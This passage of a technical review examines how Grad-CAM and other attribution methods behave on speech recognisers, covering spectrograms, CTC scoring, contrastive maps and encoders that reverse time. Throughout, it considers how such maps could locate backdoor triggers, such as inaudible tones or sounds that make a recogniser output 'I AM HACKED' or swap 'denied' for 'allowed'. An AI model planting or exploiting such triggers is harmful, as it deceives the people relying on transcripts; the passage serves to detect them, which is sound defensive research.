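Agreement with listeners is weak evidence that a Grad-CAM map is faithful to the model, though it is stronger evidence here than usual because the model is meant to predict human ratings. The agreement was modest. In 18 of 30 samples (60%), the brightest moment of the map fell within the top half of the moments that listeners had marked. If that means half of all moments, the result is hardly better than guessing. For individual listeners, the map separated marked from unmarked moments with a median score of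 0.662, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### How a spectrogram differs from a photograph

Although a spectrogram looks like a picture, its axes measure time and frequency, whereas both axes of a photograph measure space, as *Pruning vs XNOR-Net* (2021) points out.

The comparison with images works fairly well along the time axis. A word spoken a tenth of a second later is still the same word, just as a dog further to the left is still a dog. However, *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis* (2026) compares neighbouring moments of sound more to successive frames of a video than to neighbouring points in a picture.

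A pattern's meaning can change when it moves along the frequency axis. If a vowel's formants move up, listeners may hear a different vowel. In an example from *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis*, similar textures at the bottom left and top right of a photograph might both be grass, but similar textures below 50 Hz and around 17 kHz in a spectrogram are unlikely to be related.

A change of pitch shifts a voice's whole pattern of harmonics by the same distance only on a logarithmic frequency axis. A voice at 100 Hz also contains harmonics at 200 Hz, 300 Hz and so on. If the voice rises to 200 Hz, those harmonics move to 400 Hz and 600 Hz, so the gaps between them double on a linear axis. Mel bands are close to logarithmic only at higher frequencies. *Audio Spectrogram Representations for Processing with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) concludes that two-dimensional networks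 cannot treat spectrograms with a linear frequency axis in the same way as images. It suggests treating each frequency as a separate input channel, but the feature maps then have no frequency axis, so Grad-CAM can show importance only over time.

This makes Grad-CAM's averaging more of a problem for sound. A convolutional filter works the same way at every position, so one that detects steady horizontal lines responds both to a vowel's harmonic at 300 Hz and to a whistle at 3,000 Hz. A network that flattens its last feature maps into a fully connected layer, as one of the 2024 aphasia networks does, can weight those two positions differently, but Grad-CAM's averaging removes that difference.

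Sounds also overlap in a way that objects don't. In a photograph, the nearer object usually hides the one behind it, so each patch shows one thing. Simultaneous sounds add together, a property that *The Good, The Efficient and the Inductive Biases* (2024), a doctoral thesis, calls transparency. If *V* and *N* are the complex values of a voice and a noise in one spectrogram cell, the cell's energy is

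|*V* + *N*|² = |*V*|² + |*N*|² + 2 Re(*V N**),

where *N** is the complex conjugate of *N*. The last term depends on how the two waves line up, so even the energies don't add exactly. A heatmap gives the cell a single score and cannot divide it between the voice and the noise. The image underneath may not help, because a noise with one hundredth of the voice's energy raises the cell by only about 0.04 decibels on average.

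According to the same thesis, one sound usually occupies many separate frequencies. A correct heatmap for a vowel might therefore look like several unconnected stripes, which a viewer used to photographs could easily mistake for several pieces of evidence. Viewers could also be misled by patterns that look convincing but make little sense as sound, like the spectrogram textures that image-style filters generated in *Applying Visual Domain Style Transfer and Texture Synthesis Techniques to Audio* (2019).

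Coarse layers also make short sounds harder to locate. If an audio network shrank the time axis by a factor of 16, as the original image networks did with each side of a picture, a one-second recording of 100 frames would be reduced to about six columns, each 160 milliseconds wide. A 20-millisecond click would fill only a small part of one column, but in the enlarged heatmap it could look as long as a vowel.

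Convolutional networks can still classify sound well. *Music Classification* (2021), a tutorial, argues that spectrograms suit these networks because nearby values are related and patterns can shift. It adds that networks designed around harmonics have performed about as well as ordinary ones. *Explaining Spectrograms in Machine Learning* (2024) objects that networks often treat spectrograms as images without accounting for what the frequency axis represents. These positions are compatible because a network can be accurate even if people have trouble reading its heatmaps.

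In *A Study on Visualization of Voiceprint Feature*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2023) applied five other attribution methods to speaker recognition. They observed that people can easily see whether a method has marked the important features of an image, but that this is difficult to tell with sound. So they tested the methods by multiplying the input by its attribution scores and retraining the network. With integrated gradients, the error rate rose only from 3.48% to 4.21%, which they took as a sign of reliability. This is weak support, because a retrained network may identify the speaker from whatever information is left, and they report no comparison with random scores.

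### Grouping the scores by phoneme

Replacing a heatmap's patches with units that people can name can make it easier to read. In *Why Do You Say It Like That?*, Taylor, Panariello and colleagues did this for a network that distinguishes human from synthetic speech. They applied Grad-CAM to one convolutional layer on top of WavLM, which gave a heatmap over time only. The network has the CAM ending, so averaging the gradients should lose nothing if the map comes from the layer's final output. The positions on the heatmap are less reliable, because each WavLM vector may already contain information from other parts of the recording.

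They transcribed each recording with Whisper, aligned the phonemes and averaged the heatmap within each one. They did this for 680,774 recordings, including speech from 16 synthesis attacks, and made separate maps for "human" and "synthetic". With so much data, even tiny differences are statistically significant, so effect sizes are more informative. The largest effect in the "synthetic" maps was for the vowel in "go", where the attack explained 13.5% of the variation in the score, a medium effect by the paper's own scale.

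The results for pauses are more useful. Between 7% and 25% of the total attribution fell on parts without speech, depending on the attack. This suggests that the detector relies partly on silence, which a person looking at a few coloured spectrograms could easily have missed. Replacing the pauses and checking whether the detector's answers change would test this. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that Grad-CAM does not establish causes, and they leave tests that remove phonemes to future work.

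Some of the findings are more precise than the method allows. In the maps for "human", the brightest points typically lay 10 to 15 milliseconds from a phoneme boundary, compared with 37 to 56 milliseconds for points inside phonemes. But WavLM produces only one vector every 20 milliseconds, and the aligner also makes errors. A pattern across thousands of recordings could still be real, but a single map isn't reliable at that level of detail.

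The result also depends on how the scores are grouped. Heritage and colleagues tried several ways, including the average and the sum of the scores within each phoneme. With sums, every method they tested had a median correlation above 0.5 with the listeners' marks, even raw attention weights, which had shown no agreement over time (−0.020). Phoneme length is a likely reason. On a flat heatmap, a vowel lasting 20 frames gets four times the sum of a consonant lasting 5, and listeners' marks also add up to more over a longer sound.

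Averages avoid this but can dilute short events. If a heatmap has a value of 1 in two frames of a 20-frame vowel and 0 in the rest, the vowel's average is only 0.1. Grouping also cannot identify a sound that has no phoneme label. If a door slams during the vowel, any credit for the slam goes to the vowel. Credit for a backdoor's trigger played over a word would likewise go to the word's phonemes, though a trigger in a pause might show up as an unusually high score for silence.

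### Playing back the marked sound

The alternative is to let people hear the explanation. Someone can play the part of the recording under the bright patch, as Pe and colleagues did with the keys. To select by frequency as well as time, a program can multiply the spectrogram by the heatmap and convert the result back into a waveform, using the timing of the original waves. (MFCCs discard too much detail for this to work well.)

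Listening to the highlighted audio restores some of the ease of interpreting a photograph. A person who sees only a smudge at 3 kHz may immediately hear that it is a hiss, a breath or the end of the previous word. Recognising the sound can reveal an unexpected cue and suggest what to remove in a follow-up test.

But playback cannot separate sounds that share the same cells. If a voice and a fan overlap, the listener hears both and will probably attend to the voice, even if the network relied on the fan. A coarse heatmap also lets through a lot of neighbouring speech, which can make the explanation sound more sensible than it is. Some cues are inaudible, such as the 21 kHz tone in Koffas and colleagues' backdoor, which a listener would not hear unless it was first shifted to a lower frequency.

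## Which score to explain when the output is a sentence

Grad-CAM starts from the score of one class, but a transcription model has no single score for its output, so the user has to define one. The choice of score determines what Grad-CAM explains, and the method works only with scores that have an informative gradient.

| Score | Question it answers | Works with gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of one letter at one frame | What supported this letter at this moment? | Yes |
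| Probability of the whole transcript | What supported the sentence as a whole? | Yes |
| Verdict on the transcript, "correct" or "incorrect" | Which parts of the recording are enough to get the same sentence? | No |
| Log probability of a token, given the earlier tokens | What supported this token once the earlier text was in place? | Yes |
| Change in the probabilities of all possible next tokens | What affected the choice of token in any way? | No |
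| Preference for one word over another | Why this word and not that one? | Yes |

A verdict changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The change in the probabilities has its minimum, zero, at the original input, so its gradient there is also zero. Explaining either score therefore requires perturbation methods.

### One letter at one frame

The DeepSpeech study, *Visualizing Automatic Speech Recognition*, explained single letters. DeepSpeech computes 26 MFCCs for every frame. A recurrent network then takes each frame with the nine before it and the nine after it, and outputs a probability for each of 28 characters. A language model turns the characters into text. The study explained only the network. If the network's most probable characters spelled "artikle" and the language model corrected it to "article", a map for the "k" would explain a letter that isn't in the transcript.

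The researchers applied three attribution methods to 360 recordings: saliency maps, layer-wise relevance propagation, and SHAP. The saliency maps use the size of the derivative and ignore its sign. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a payoff. A part's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that part is added to those already present, taken over every order in which the parts could be added.

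The three maps differed considerably, though the study describes the differences only in words and does not measure overlap. In the saliency maps, the lowest and some of the highest MFCCs mattered most, and the fifth to the twentieth mattered less. Relevance propagation put most of the attribution on the first ten MFCCs. SHAP spread it evenly over all 26, but clearly separated frames with letters from frames with spaces.

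Some of this disagreement probably comes from the settings. SHAP removed a value by replacing it with the median over frames that contained letters, which the researchers suggest may be why letters and spaces looked so different. They preferred relevance propagation because it was fast and detailed, but neither quality is evidence that its maps were faithful.

How the maps are combined also matters. Each letter has its own map of 19 frames by 26 coefficients. The study's main illustration adds up each map's 19 frames and plots the total at the letter's position, so a bright column shows that a letter had strong support but not when the supporting sound occurred. Another version in the study adds up what each moment contributed to all the letters around it, which is closer to what most people expect from a heatmap.

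### The whole transcript

The probability of a whole CTC transcript does not tie a letter to one frame, because it adds up all the alignments. Suppose a recording has two frames and the model knows only the letter "a" and the blank. If "a" has probability 0.6 in the first frame and 0.5 in the second, the only string that does not reduce to "a" is two blanks. The transcript "a" therefore has probability

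P = 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

The derivative of P with respect to each frame's probability is the chance that the other frame is blank. The derivative is 0.5 for the first frame and 0.4 for the second, so both appear to matter.

If the first frame's probability rises to 0.99, the second frame's derivative falls to 0.01, even though the second frame is unchanged and would still give the transcript a probability of 0.5 on its own. Gradients understate redundant evidence. Removing one frame at a time has the same problem, because blanking the second frame lowers P only from 0.995 to 0.99. Shapley values do better, giving the second frame about 0.25 and the first about 0.74, because they also count the case in which the second frame is added before the first.

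A gradient map could understate the importance of a backdoor's trigger in the same way. If an attacker repeats a sound throughout the recording and several copies support the same token, each copy may look unimportant in the map, even though removing all of them would change the transcript.

Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023), in *Explanations for Automatic Speech Recognition*, also looked at the transcript as a whole, but labelled it correct or incorrect instead of using its probability. Their framework, X-ASR, silences random frames of the recording, runs the recogniser again and compares the new transcript with the original. The strict test for "correct" requires identical wording, or a word error rate of zero. (The word error rate is the number of inserted, deleted and substituted words divided by the length of the original.) The looser test turns both transcripts into vectors with Sentence-BERT,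 a language model that represents meaning, and requires a similarity above 0.5. Under this test, "I like apple" could count as correct when the original is "I'd like an apple".

X-ASR ranks the frames by one of three methods:

- Statistical fault localisation (SFL), which comes from software testing, counts how often the transcript stayed correct with each frame silenced and with it left in.
- Causal gives each block of audio a responsibility of 1/(1 + *k*), where *k* is the smallest number of other blocks that one must silence before silencing this block changes the verdict.
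- LIME fits a simple linear model to the results of the random changes.

The framework then adds frames in order of rank until the transcript is correct again, and the resulting set is the explanation. Causal's definition suits redundant evidence. If either of two blocks is enough to produce the transcript, silencing one changes nothing, but the transcript then depends on the other, so both get a responsibility of 1/2.

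The explanations were large when Wu and colleagues tested Google's recogniser, Sphinx and DeepSpeech on 100 recordings. With the strict test, Causal's explanations contained 92% of the frames on average, so they did little to show which parts of the audio mattered. Wu and colleagues considered SFL with the looser test a good compromise, at 56% of the frames.

They also measured how many of the selected frames stayed the same when they explained a different recogniser's transcript of the same recording. This consistency measure favours large explanations, since two random selections of 92% of the frames would share about 92% of the frames they contain. An explanation also scores lower when it reflects a real difference between recognisers.

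Wu later repeated the work on 2,000 recordings and tested different similarity thresholds on 20 of them. Raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.75 increased the size of Causal's explanations from 30% to 58% of the frames. Wu concludes in the thesis that SFL and Causal were more consistent than LIME, but in the thesis's own tables LIME was more consistent under the looser test. For Google and Sphinx on the Common Voice recordings, LIME scored 0.89, SFL 0.80 and Causal 0.63.

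X-ASR works even on commercial recognisers whose networks are secret. Wu left out Grad-CAM because it needs access to the network. But judging the transcript as a whole is too coarse for a backdoor that changes one word. Changing "denied" to "allowed" counts the same as garbling the entire sentence under the strict test, and might not count under the looser test because the rest of the sentence is identical.

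### One token at a time

Explaining one token of a CTC transcript requires the probability of that token given the ones before it. The network only gives probabilities for frames, but the token's probability can be calculated from prefix scores. The prefix score of "ab" is the total probability of all transcripts that begin with "ab". Dividing it by the prefix score of "a" gives the probability of "b" after "a".

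Take two frames again, now with two letters:

| | "a" | "b" | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| First frame | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Second frame | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

A transcript begins with "a" if the first frame is "a", or if the first frame is blank and the second is "a". The prefix score of "a" is therefore 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.66. The prefix score of "ab" is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, so the probability that "b" follows an initial "a" is 0.42/0.66, or about 0.64.

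This score depends on the first frame as well as the second. If the first frame's "a" rises to 0.7 and its blank falls to 0.2, the score for "b" rises to 0.66, because an "a" in the first frame leaves the second free for "b". So a correct map for one token can highlight the sound of a neighbouring token.

*Gradient-Based Speech-to-Text Alignment for Any ASR Model* (Zeyer, Schlüter and Ney, 2026) uses prefix scores to take gradients for single tokens in CTC models and transducers, as part of a wider comparison of ways to time words. Working through the frames in order makes the scores efficient to calculate, but the gradients are slow to compute. For one CTC model, the backward pass through the prefix calculation took 212 milliseconds per second of audio, compared with 57 for the network itself.

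The unit of text also has to be one the model learned to produce. When Zeyer and colleagues scored single characters instead of the usual word pieces with the CTC model Parakeet, the average error of the gradient-based word boundaries rose from 117 to 4,167 milliseconds. The probability of each character was still well defined, but its gradient no longer identified the right part of the recording.

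### Words that the earlier text decides

Encoder-decoder models and speech language models don't need prefix scores because they already score one token at a time. But a token's score may depend mostly on the earlier text, with little direct influence from the audio.

French homophones provide a good test. *Livre* ("book") and *livres* ("books") sound the same, and a listener tells them apart by other words, such as *le* or *les*. Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2023), in *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers*, collected 1,000 recordings of such homophones that all their models transcribed correctly. When they silenced the cue word in the audio but left it in the decoder's text, Whisper's confidence in the ambiguous word hardly changed. When they blanked out the cue in the text but left the audio intact, confidence fell significantly. CTC models,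 which have no earlier text to use, lost confidence when the cue was silenced.

An audio map for *livres* in Whisper should therefore leave *les* almost blank. This is correct for a score that holds the earlier text fixed, but the map is easy to misread. The sound of *les* still mattered, because it led the decoder to write *les*.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the gap can be. Suppose the decoder writes *les* with probability 0.95 and *le* otherwise, then writes *livres* with probability 0.98 after *les* and 0.03 after *le*. The overall probability of *livres* is about 0.93. If silencing the article makes the decoder equally likely to write *le* or *les*, that probability falls to about 0.5. If *les* is held fixed in the text, the probability of *livres* stays at 0.98 when the article is silenced.

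The same thing could happen in a backdoored model that outputs "I AM HACKED". The trigger may determine only the first word, with the model then completing the phrase it learned from the poisoned data. A map for "HACKED" could then miss the trigger completely. It is safer to explain the first token that differs from the spoken words, or to regenerate the transcript after each change to the audio.

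Context can also affect the output before the decoder writes anything. For *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) generated 700 recordings in which an unlikely word sounds like a likely one, such as "white lice" instead of "white rice". Whisper wrote a more plausible word in 153 cases and Qwen2-Audio, a speech language model, in 251. They report that this bias arises partly in the encoder. Mohebbi and colleagues found that Whisper combined words mostly in its decoder, but they tested smaller versions of the model, and the difference between encoder and decoder narrowed as model size increased.

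Many audio maps hide the role of text by the way they scale the scores. In *Listening with Attention*, Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026) combined attention weights with the gradient of each token's log probability, then scaled the result so that each token's scores add up to 1 over the frames. A full stop therefore gets as much total attribution as a long word, even if the decoder hardly used the audio to write it.

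*Dr. SHAP-AV* (Cappellazzo, Petridis and Pantic, 2026) has a similar limit. It studies recognisers that use both sound and video of the speaker's lips, calculating Shapley values for each token's log probability and dividing the credit between sound and video. Sound still received 38% to 46% of the credit when the noise was ten times as powerful as the speech. But the two shares always add up to 100%, so the text the recogniser has already produced gets no credit.

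The calculation starts from the token's log probability with all sound and video masked, so this starting value already includes the text's contribution. If the text alone gives a token a probability of 0.8 and the full input raises it to 0.9, the sound and video share a gain of only 0.12 in log probability. If the text alone gives 0.01 and the full input again gives 0.9, the gain is 4.5. Reporting this total next to the shares would show how much the sound and video contributed.

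Recordings without speech are an extreme case. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) tested three of OpenAI's Whisper models on 1,810 clips of silence, music and other sounds, and every model produced text for every clip. According to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), the decoder can give fluent text a high probability even with little or no evidence of speech. A map whose values must add up to 1 would still attribute the words to some part of a silent clip.

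Fucci and colleagues addressed the problem by making a second map that scores the earlier tokens. On average, the token just before the one being explained scored highest. Some sensible links went further back, such as from a closing bracket to its opening bracket, or from a question mark to "what". The audio maps for punctuation and for the word "years" were scattered, and the decoder often seemed to output "years" because it had just output a number.

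The audio and text maps cannot show how much the sound and the text each contributed to a token, because Fucci and colleagues rescaled each map separately to the same mean and spread before putting both on a common scale. Doubling every score in the audio map would therefore leave the rescaled map unchanged. The maps can still be compared by how concentrated their scores are, but a concentrated map can reflect a weak influence.

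### Any change in the prediction

Fucci and colleagues also used a different score from most earlier work. They measured how far a change to the input shifted the probabilities of all possible next tokens, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ_v *p*(*v*) ln(*p*(*v*)/*p̃*(*v*)),

where *p* is the original probability of token *v* and *p̃* its probability after the change.

In their deletion test on transcription, this score reached 92.54, compared with 87.44 for the change in the token's own probability (higher is better). It also did better on translation. But the test removed what the maps marked for the whole sentence and counted any damage to the transcript, so it suits a score that registers every kind of change. The test is weaker evidence of whether a map explains why the model chose a particular token.

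The divergence is never negative, so it cannot separate evidence for a token from evidence against it. Suppose a model gives "off" a probability of 0.9 and "on" 0.1. Removing one sound lowers "off" to 0.7, which gives a divergence of about 0.12. Removing another raises "off" to 0.99, which gives about 0.14. The second sound scores higher as an explanation of "off", although it was evidence against that word. This is a serious drawback for someone trying to separate a trigger from the speech it overrides.

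### One word against another

A contrastive explanation compares the chosen word with a named alternative. *The Unheard Alternative* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first such method for models that turn speech into text, and tested it on translation from English into languages with grammatical gender. When a speaker says "I am curious", the Italian translation uses either the masculine *curioso* or the feminine *curiosa*, and the only evidence for the choice may be the speaker's voice.

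Conti and colleagues measure the change in the chosen word's share of its and the rival word's combined probability, *p*(chosen)/(*p*(chosen) + *p*(rival)). This replaced the more obvious score, which is the fall in the chosen word's probability minus the fall in the rival's. They found that the earlier score hardly worked when the model strongly preferred one word, because the rival's probability was too small to affect the result.

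Suppose a recogniser gives "off" a probability of 0.9 and "on" 0.001. Someone removes two parts of the recording in turn:

| | "off" | "on" | Difference score | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vowel removed | 0.45 | 0.0005 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Trigger removed | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

The vowel supports both words equally, so it cannot explain the choice between them. The relative score gives it a score of zero, but the difference score ranks it above the trigger. Subtracting the Grad-CAM map for "on" from the map for "off" avoids this fault, because Grad-CAM uses the scores before the softmax, where even a very unlikely word has a score of ordinary size.

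Conti and colleagues' results on English-to-French translation fit the example. Maps from the difference score had a correlation of 0.93 with ordinary maps for the chosen word, compared with 0.33 for maps from the relative score. When they deleted the 2% of the audio that the difference score ranked highest, both gendered forms disappeared from more than 80% of the translations. With the relative score, one of the two forms remained in over 30% of cases even after they deleted the top 20%.

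Deleting the top 5% by the relative score also changed the gender of over 70% of the feminine words that survived in either masculine or feminine form. For masculine words, the figure levelled off at about 30%. Conti and colleagues suggest that the model may use the masculine by default, in which case there is no sound responsible for it to delete. A backdoor could produce a similar asymmetry, since the trigger can be deleted but the normal output may be what the model writes without it.

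A word can span several tokens, so the token "off" may be the whole word or the start of "office". Its probability therefore overstates the probability of the word "off". Conti and colleagues corrected for this by including the probability that a new word starts next. In their tests, the correction made little difference to the maps, but it fixed a few cases in which the simpler calculation ranked the rejected word first.

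Nobody appears to have tested this method on a backdoored recogniser, and Conti and colleagues tested it only on translation. It seems well suited to an attack that replaces one word, because the investigator can compare the word the recogniser wrote with the word actually spoken, given the same preceding text. The result depends heavily on which rival word is chosen. Comparing "allowed" with "denied" could reveal the trigger, while comparing it with "aloud", which sounds the same, would mostly reveal how the model uses context.

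## Whether positions inside a recogniser still match moments in the audio

Grad-CAM enlarges its map to the size of the input, which is only valid if a position 30% of the way along the layer describes the sound 30% of the way through the recording. This is roughly true after convolutions, but most current transcription models also contain self-attention, after which each position can include information from the whole recording.

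A self-attention layer computes a weighted sum over all positions for each position *t*:

*z*_t = Σ_u *α*_t,u · *v*_u,

where *v*_u is a transformed copy of the vector at position *u*, and the weights *α*_t,u add up to 1 for each *t*. The network works out the weights anew for every recording. Nothing in the formula ties *z*_t to the sound at moment *t*.

Suppose a layer has three positions and one channel that responds to a trigger. The trigger is at the end of the recording, so the channel's values are [0 0 4]. Each position's new value is a weighted sum of these values. The first position's sum gives the third position a weight of 80%, the second's gives all the weight to itself, and the third's gives itself only 10%. The result is [3.2 0 0.4], and a Grad-CAM map made from it would place the trigger at the start.

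Networks usually add a layer's input back to its output through a residual connection. In the example this gives [3.2 0 4.4], so the brightest point is at the end again, with a second bright point at the start. How well positions still match moments in the audio therefore depends on how large the attention output is compared with the input added back to it.

### An encoder that reverses time

The most extreme known failure occurs in the Conformer, a widely used speech encoder that combines self-attention with convolution. In *The Conformer Encoder May Reverse the Time Dimension*, Schmitt, Zeyer and colleagues (2025) trained encoder-decoder recognisers with twelve Conformer blocks. In 12 of 13 training runs with different random seeds, the encoder's output was in reverse time order. The decoder started near the end of that output for the first word and moved towards the start as it produced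 the rest. In two of those 12 runs, the encoder also shuffled some segments.

The reversed models could still transcribe. On the harder development set of LibriSpeech, a corpus of audiobook recordings, their word error rates ranged from 6.8% to 21.6%, compared with 5.8% for a model that kept the normal order. A user would probably not suspect a problem from an error rate of 6.8%, but a Grad-CAM map from the last encoder layer would be reversed in time. In a six-second recording, a trigger half a second from the start would appear half a second from the end, and an investigator who cut out the bright part would remove the wrong sound.

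Schmitt and colleagues traced the reversal to the early stages of training:

1. The decoder's cross-attention first settled on the opening few encoder positions, probably because silence or padding makes them easy to recognise. Forcing it onto the middle position instead gave almost the same training loss after one pass through the data (6.30 and 6.29), so the choice had little to do with the speech there.
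2. At this stage the decoder worked mostly as a language model. The little help it got from the audio came through those few positions, so the encoder's self-attention gathered information from the whole recording there.
3. The cross-attention then found a second useful position, which happened to lie towards the end. The easiest information to use next was the first token of the transcript, so self-attention copied that token's sound from the start of the recording to this late position.
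4. For each following token, the easiest position to find was right beside the previous one. The tokens therefore filled the encoder's output from the end towards the start.

The reversal happened in the tenth block, where the output of self-attention had an average norm (vector length) of 60, compared with 23 for the residual connection. A Conformer block rescales its output at the end, so the self-attention output dominated and the original order disappeared. A standard transformer has an unbroken residual path from input to output, so Schmitt and colleagues do not expect it to reverse time easily.

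To find where the order reversed, the researchers used gradients to measure how strongly each token's log probability responded to each position in each layer. At the encoder's input, the plot of tokens against positions ran in the normal order, because the first word depended on the first sounds. After the ninth block, the plot showed two crossing diagonals, one in each order, and after the tenth, only the reversed diagonal remained. Even in a reversed model, input gradients located word boundaries with an average error of 72 milliseconds, compared with 56 in a normal one.

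Reversal is probably rare in practice. Schmitt and colleagues never saw it when they added a CTC loss, which forces the encoder to keep tokens in order and which many toolkits include by default. They also prevented it by switching off self-attention for the first pass through the data, or by leaving out transcripts longer than 75 tokens. But someone who downloads a model may not know how its makers trained it, and if they suspect a backdoor, they have little reason to trust the makers' description.

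### Timing across sixteen models

Zeyer and colleagues later measured timing in sixteen recognisers from all four families of transcription model. For token *a*_s and audio frame *x*_t, they computed

*G*_s,t = log ‖∂ log *p*(*a*_s | *a*₁, …, *a*_s−1, *x*) / ∂*x*_t‖.

Each token's value at a frame is the logarithm of the gradient's length at that frame. For CTC models and transducers, the token's probability comes from prefix scores. A softmax over time turns each token's values into shares that add up to 1. A search then divides the recording into the transcript's words, in order and with optional silence between them, to maximise the total score.

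The table gives the average word-boundary error for nine of the models on Buckeye, a corpus of spontaneous speech. The baseline is each model's own timing, which comes from frame-by-frame probabilities in CTC models and transducers, and from attention weights in the other models.

| Model | Family | Error with gradients (ms) | Error with the model's own timing (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLS-R | CTC | 81 | 44 |
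| Parakeet CTC | CTC | 117 | 99 |
| FastConformer (streaming) | CTC | 158 | 366 |
| Parakeet RNN-T | Transducer | 147 | 93 |
| Emformer (streaming) | Transducer | 139 | 399 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | Encoder-decoder | 53 | 49 |
| OWLS-1B | Encoder-decoder | 180 | 51 |
| Voxtral | Speech language model | 74 | 52 |
| Canary-Qwen | Speech language model | 99 | 211 |

Gradients were more accurate than attention for only four of the sixteen models, Canary-Qwen and the three streaming models. The comparison somewhat favours attention, because Zeyer and colleagues used recordings with known word boundaries to choose the best attention heads, while the gradient method needed no such choice.

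Streaming models transcribe while the person is still talking. They tend to output a word some time after it was spoken, presumably because waiting gives them more context. Zeyer and colleagues took gradients at different depths to see where this delay arises. In the next table, a negative offset means the boundaries were too early on average, and a positive one means they were too late.

| Where they took the gradient | FastConformer (streaming CTC): error (ms) | Offset (ms) | Whisper-large-v3: error (ms) | Offset (ms) |
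|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrogram | 158 | −80 | 53 | −10 |
| Start of encoder | 152 | −63 | 44 | −9 |
| One quarter up | 145 | −33 | 42 | −9 |
| Halfway up | 146 | +73 | 41 | −9 |
| Three quarters up | 229 | +196 | 39 | −9 |
| Encoder output | 305 | +274 | 42 | −13 |

In the streaming model, information about a word shifts later in time as it moves up through the encoder, by about 350 milliseconds in total, which is longer than many short words. A Grad-CAM map from the last layer, the usual choice, could therefore easily mark the word after the one that mattered. CTC training, which this model uses, may keep the words in order but does not prevent this delay.

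Positions in Whisper-large-v3's encoder still match moments in the audio at every depth. The most accurate layer was three quarters of the way up, but the encoder output was only 3 milliseconds worse. Zeyer and colleagues picked the most accurate layer from the same Buckeye results, which favours it slightly. That layer also did well on TIMIT, a corpus of read sentences, with an error of 33 milliseconds, compared with 42 for cross-attention.

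A late layer can give less accurate timing than an earlier one even when the recogniser doesn't stream. OWSM-CTC makes predictions at several depths, and the timing error from gradients on Buckeye rose from 145 milliseconds at the sixth block to 198 at the 27th and last. So a layer that suits one recogniser may not suit another.

Gradients taken at the input can also be shifted in time. Zeyer and colleagues found that in MMS-FA, a CTC model built for timing words, gradients placed the starts and ends of words about 90 milliseconds early. This conflicts with Schmitt and colleagues' argument that input gradients cannot be shifted once a model works reasonably well. The model may use the sound just before each word, since speakers begin to shape a sound before they produce it. If so, the gradients correctly show which audio the model uses, even though they are inaccurate as a measure of word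 timing.

### Why locating a word does not explain it

The most accurate timing in the comparison came from the Montreal Forced Aligner, a separate program that uses no information from the recognisers. Its average error on Buckeye was 32 milliseconds. A method that explained each recogniser perfectly might well score worse on timing, because recognisers also use evidence outside the word. If the decoder chose *livres* because the audio contained *les*, a map that marks only *livres* has good timing but leaves out the reason for the plural.

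Much of the accuracy also comes from the search procedure. Gradients respond even in silent parts of a recording, so Zeyer and colleagues gave more weight to louder frames and adjusted the score for silence in each frame. A heatmap of the raw gradients would include neither adjustment. With a fixed score for silence and no loudness weighting, the error rose from 53 to 99 milliseconds for Whisper-large-v3 and from 74 to 174 milliseconds for Voxtral.

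The search procedure also assigns at least one frame to every token, including any that the model made up. In a backdoored model, it would give each word of "I AM HACKED" a place in the recording even if a single click had triggered the whole phrase.

Timing also cannot distinguish the trigger from the word when the two overlap, as in GhostWord's attack on single words. The gradient would be large at the same moment whether the recogniser relied on the speech or on the trigger. Because the formula uses only the gradient's magnitude, it cannot show whether a sound supported the token or counted against it.

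### Cross-attention as an explanation

An encoder-decoder model computes cross-attention weights whenever it transcribes, so obtaining them takes almost no extra computation. When plotted, they look like a heatmap. Software that adds word timings to Whisper's transcripts often uses them.

It is less obvious which weights to plot, because Whisper-medium has 24 decoder layers with 16 attention heads each, and every head has its own weights. Yeh, Meng and Tang (2025), in *Whisper Has an Internal Word Aligner*, found that most of the 384 heads are useless for timing words. They scored methods by F1, which combines the share of predicted boundaries that are right with the share of true boundaries found. With a tolerance of 50 milliseconds on TIMIT, Whisper's default set of heads scored 41.2, and the average over the upper half of the layers scored 64.0.

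Yeh and colleagues raised the score to 80.7 without any training by keeping the ten heads with the most concentrated weights and feeding the finished transcript back to the decoder one letter at a time. Gradients scored only 63.2, but the comparison was uneven because the gradients were computed for whole word pieces instead of letters. Among methods that used word pieces, gradients scored about the same as the average over the upper layers. Zeyer and colleagues later found that switching from word pieces to letters cut the gradient error in Whisper-large-v3 from 108 to 53 milliseconds.

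Cross-attention may track timing well and still not explain the output. *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (Papi, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) compared cross-attention with maps from SPES, the perturbation method, in three models with Conformer encoders. The weights of individual heads mostly matched the SPES maps poorly. Averages over heads and layers correlated better, at 0.49 to 0.63 depending on the model, the language and whether the task was transcription or translation.

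Papi and colleagues conclude that cross-attention captures about 50% of what mattered in the input. This reads a correlation as a share, which it is not. The share of the variation in one map that a straight-line fit to the other explains is the square of the correlation, here between 24% and 40%. Even that share is not a share of the model's reasons, since SPES is itself an estimate. (Papi and colleagues call it a "silver reference" because no true explanation is available.)

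Papi and colleagues also made maps of the encoder's output, by blanking encoder positions instead of parts of the spectrogram. Cross-attention matched these maps better than it matched the spectrogram maps, with correlations of 0.52 to 0.75. This fits the idea that the encoder moves information between positions, so that the decoder draws on a position that no longer matches the original sound. Large-scale reversal of the sequence is an unlikely cause, because the models were trained with CTC losses.

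Some of the difference may come from how Papi and colleagues reduced the spectrogram maps, rather than from mixing. To compare a spectrogram map with attention weights, they had to reduce it to one value per encoder position. On their development data, averaging the cells gave a correlation of 0.459, while taking the maximum gave 0.572. The maps of the encoder's output needed no such reduction.

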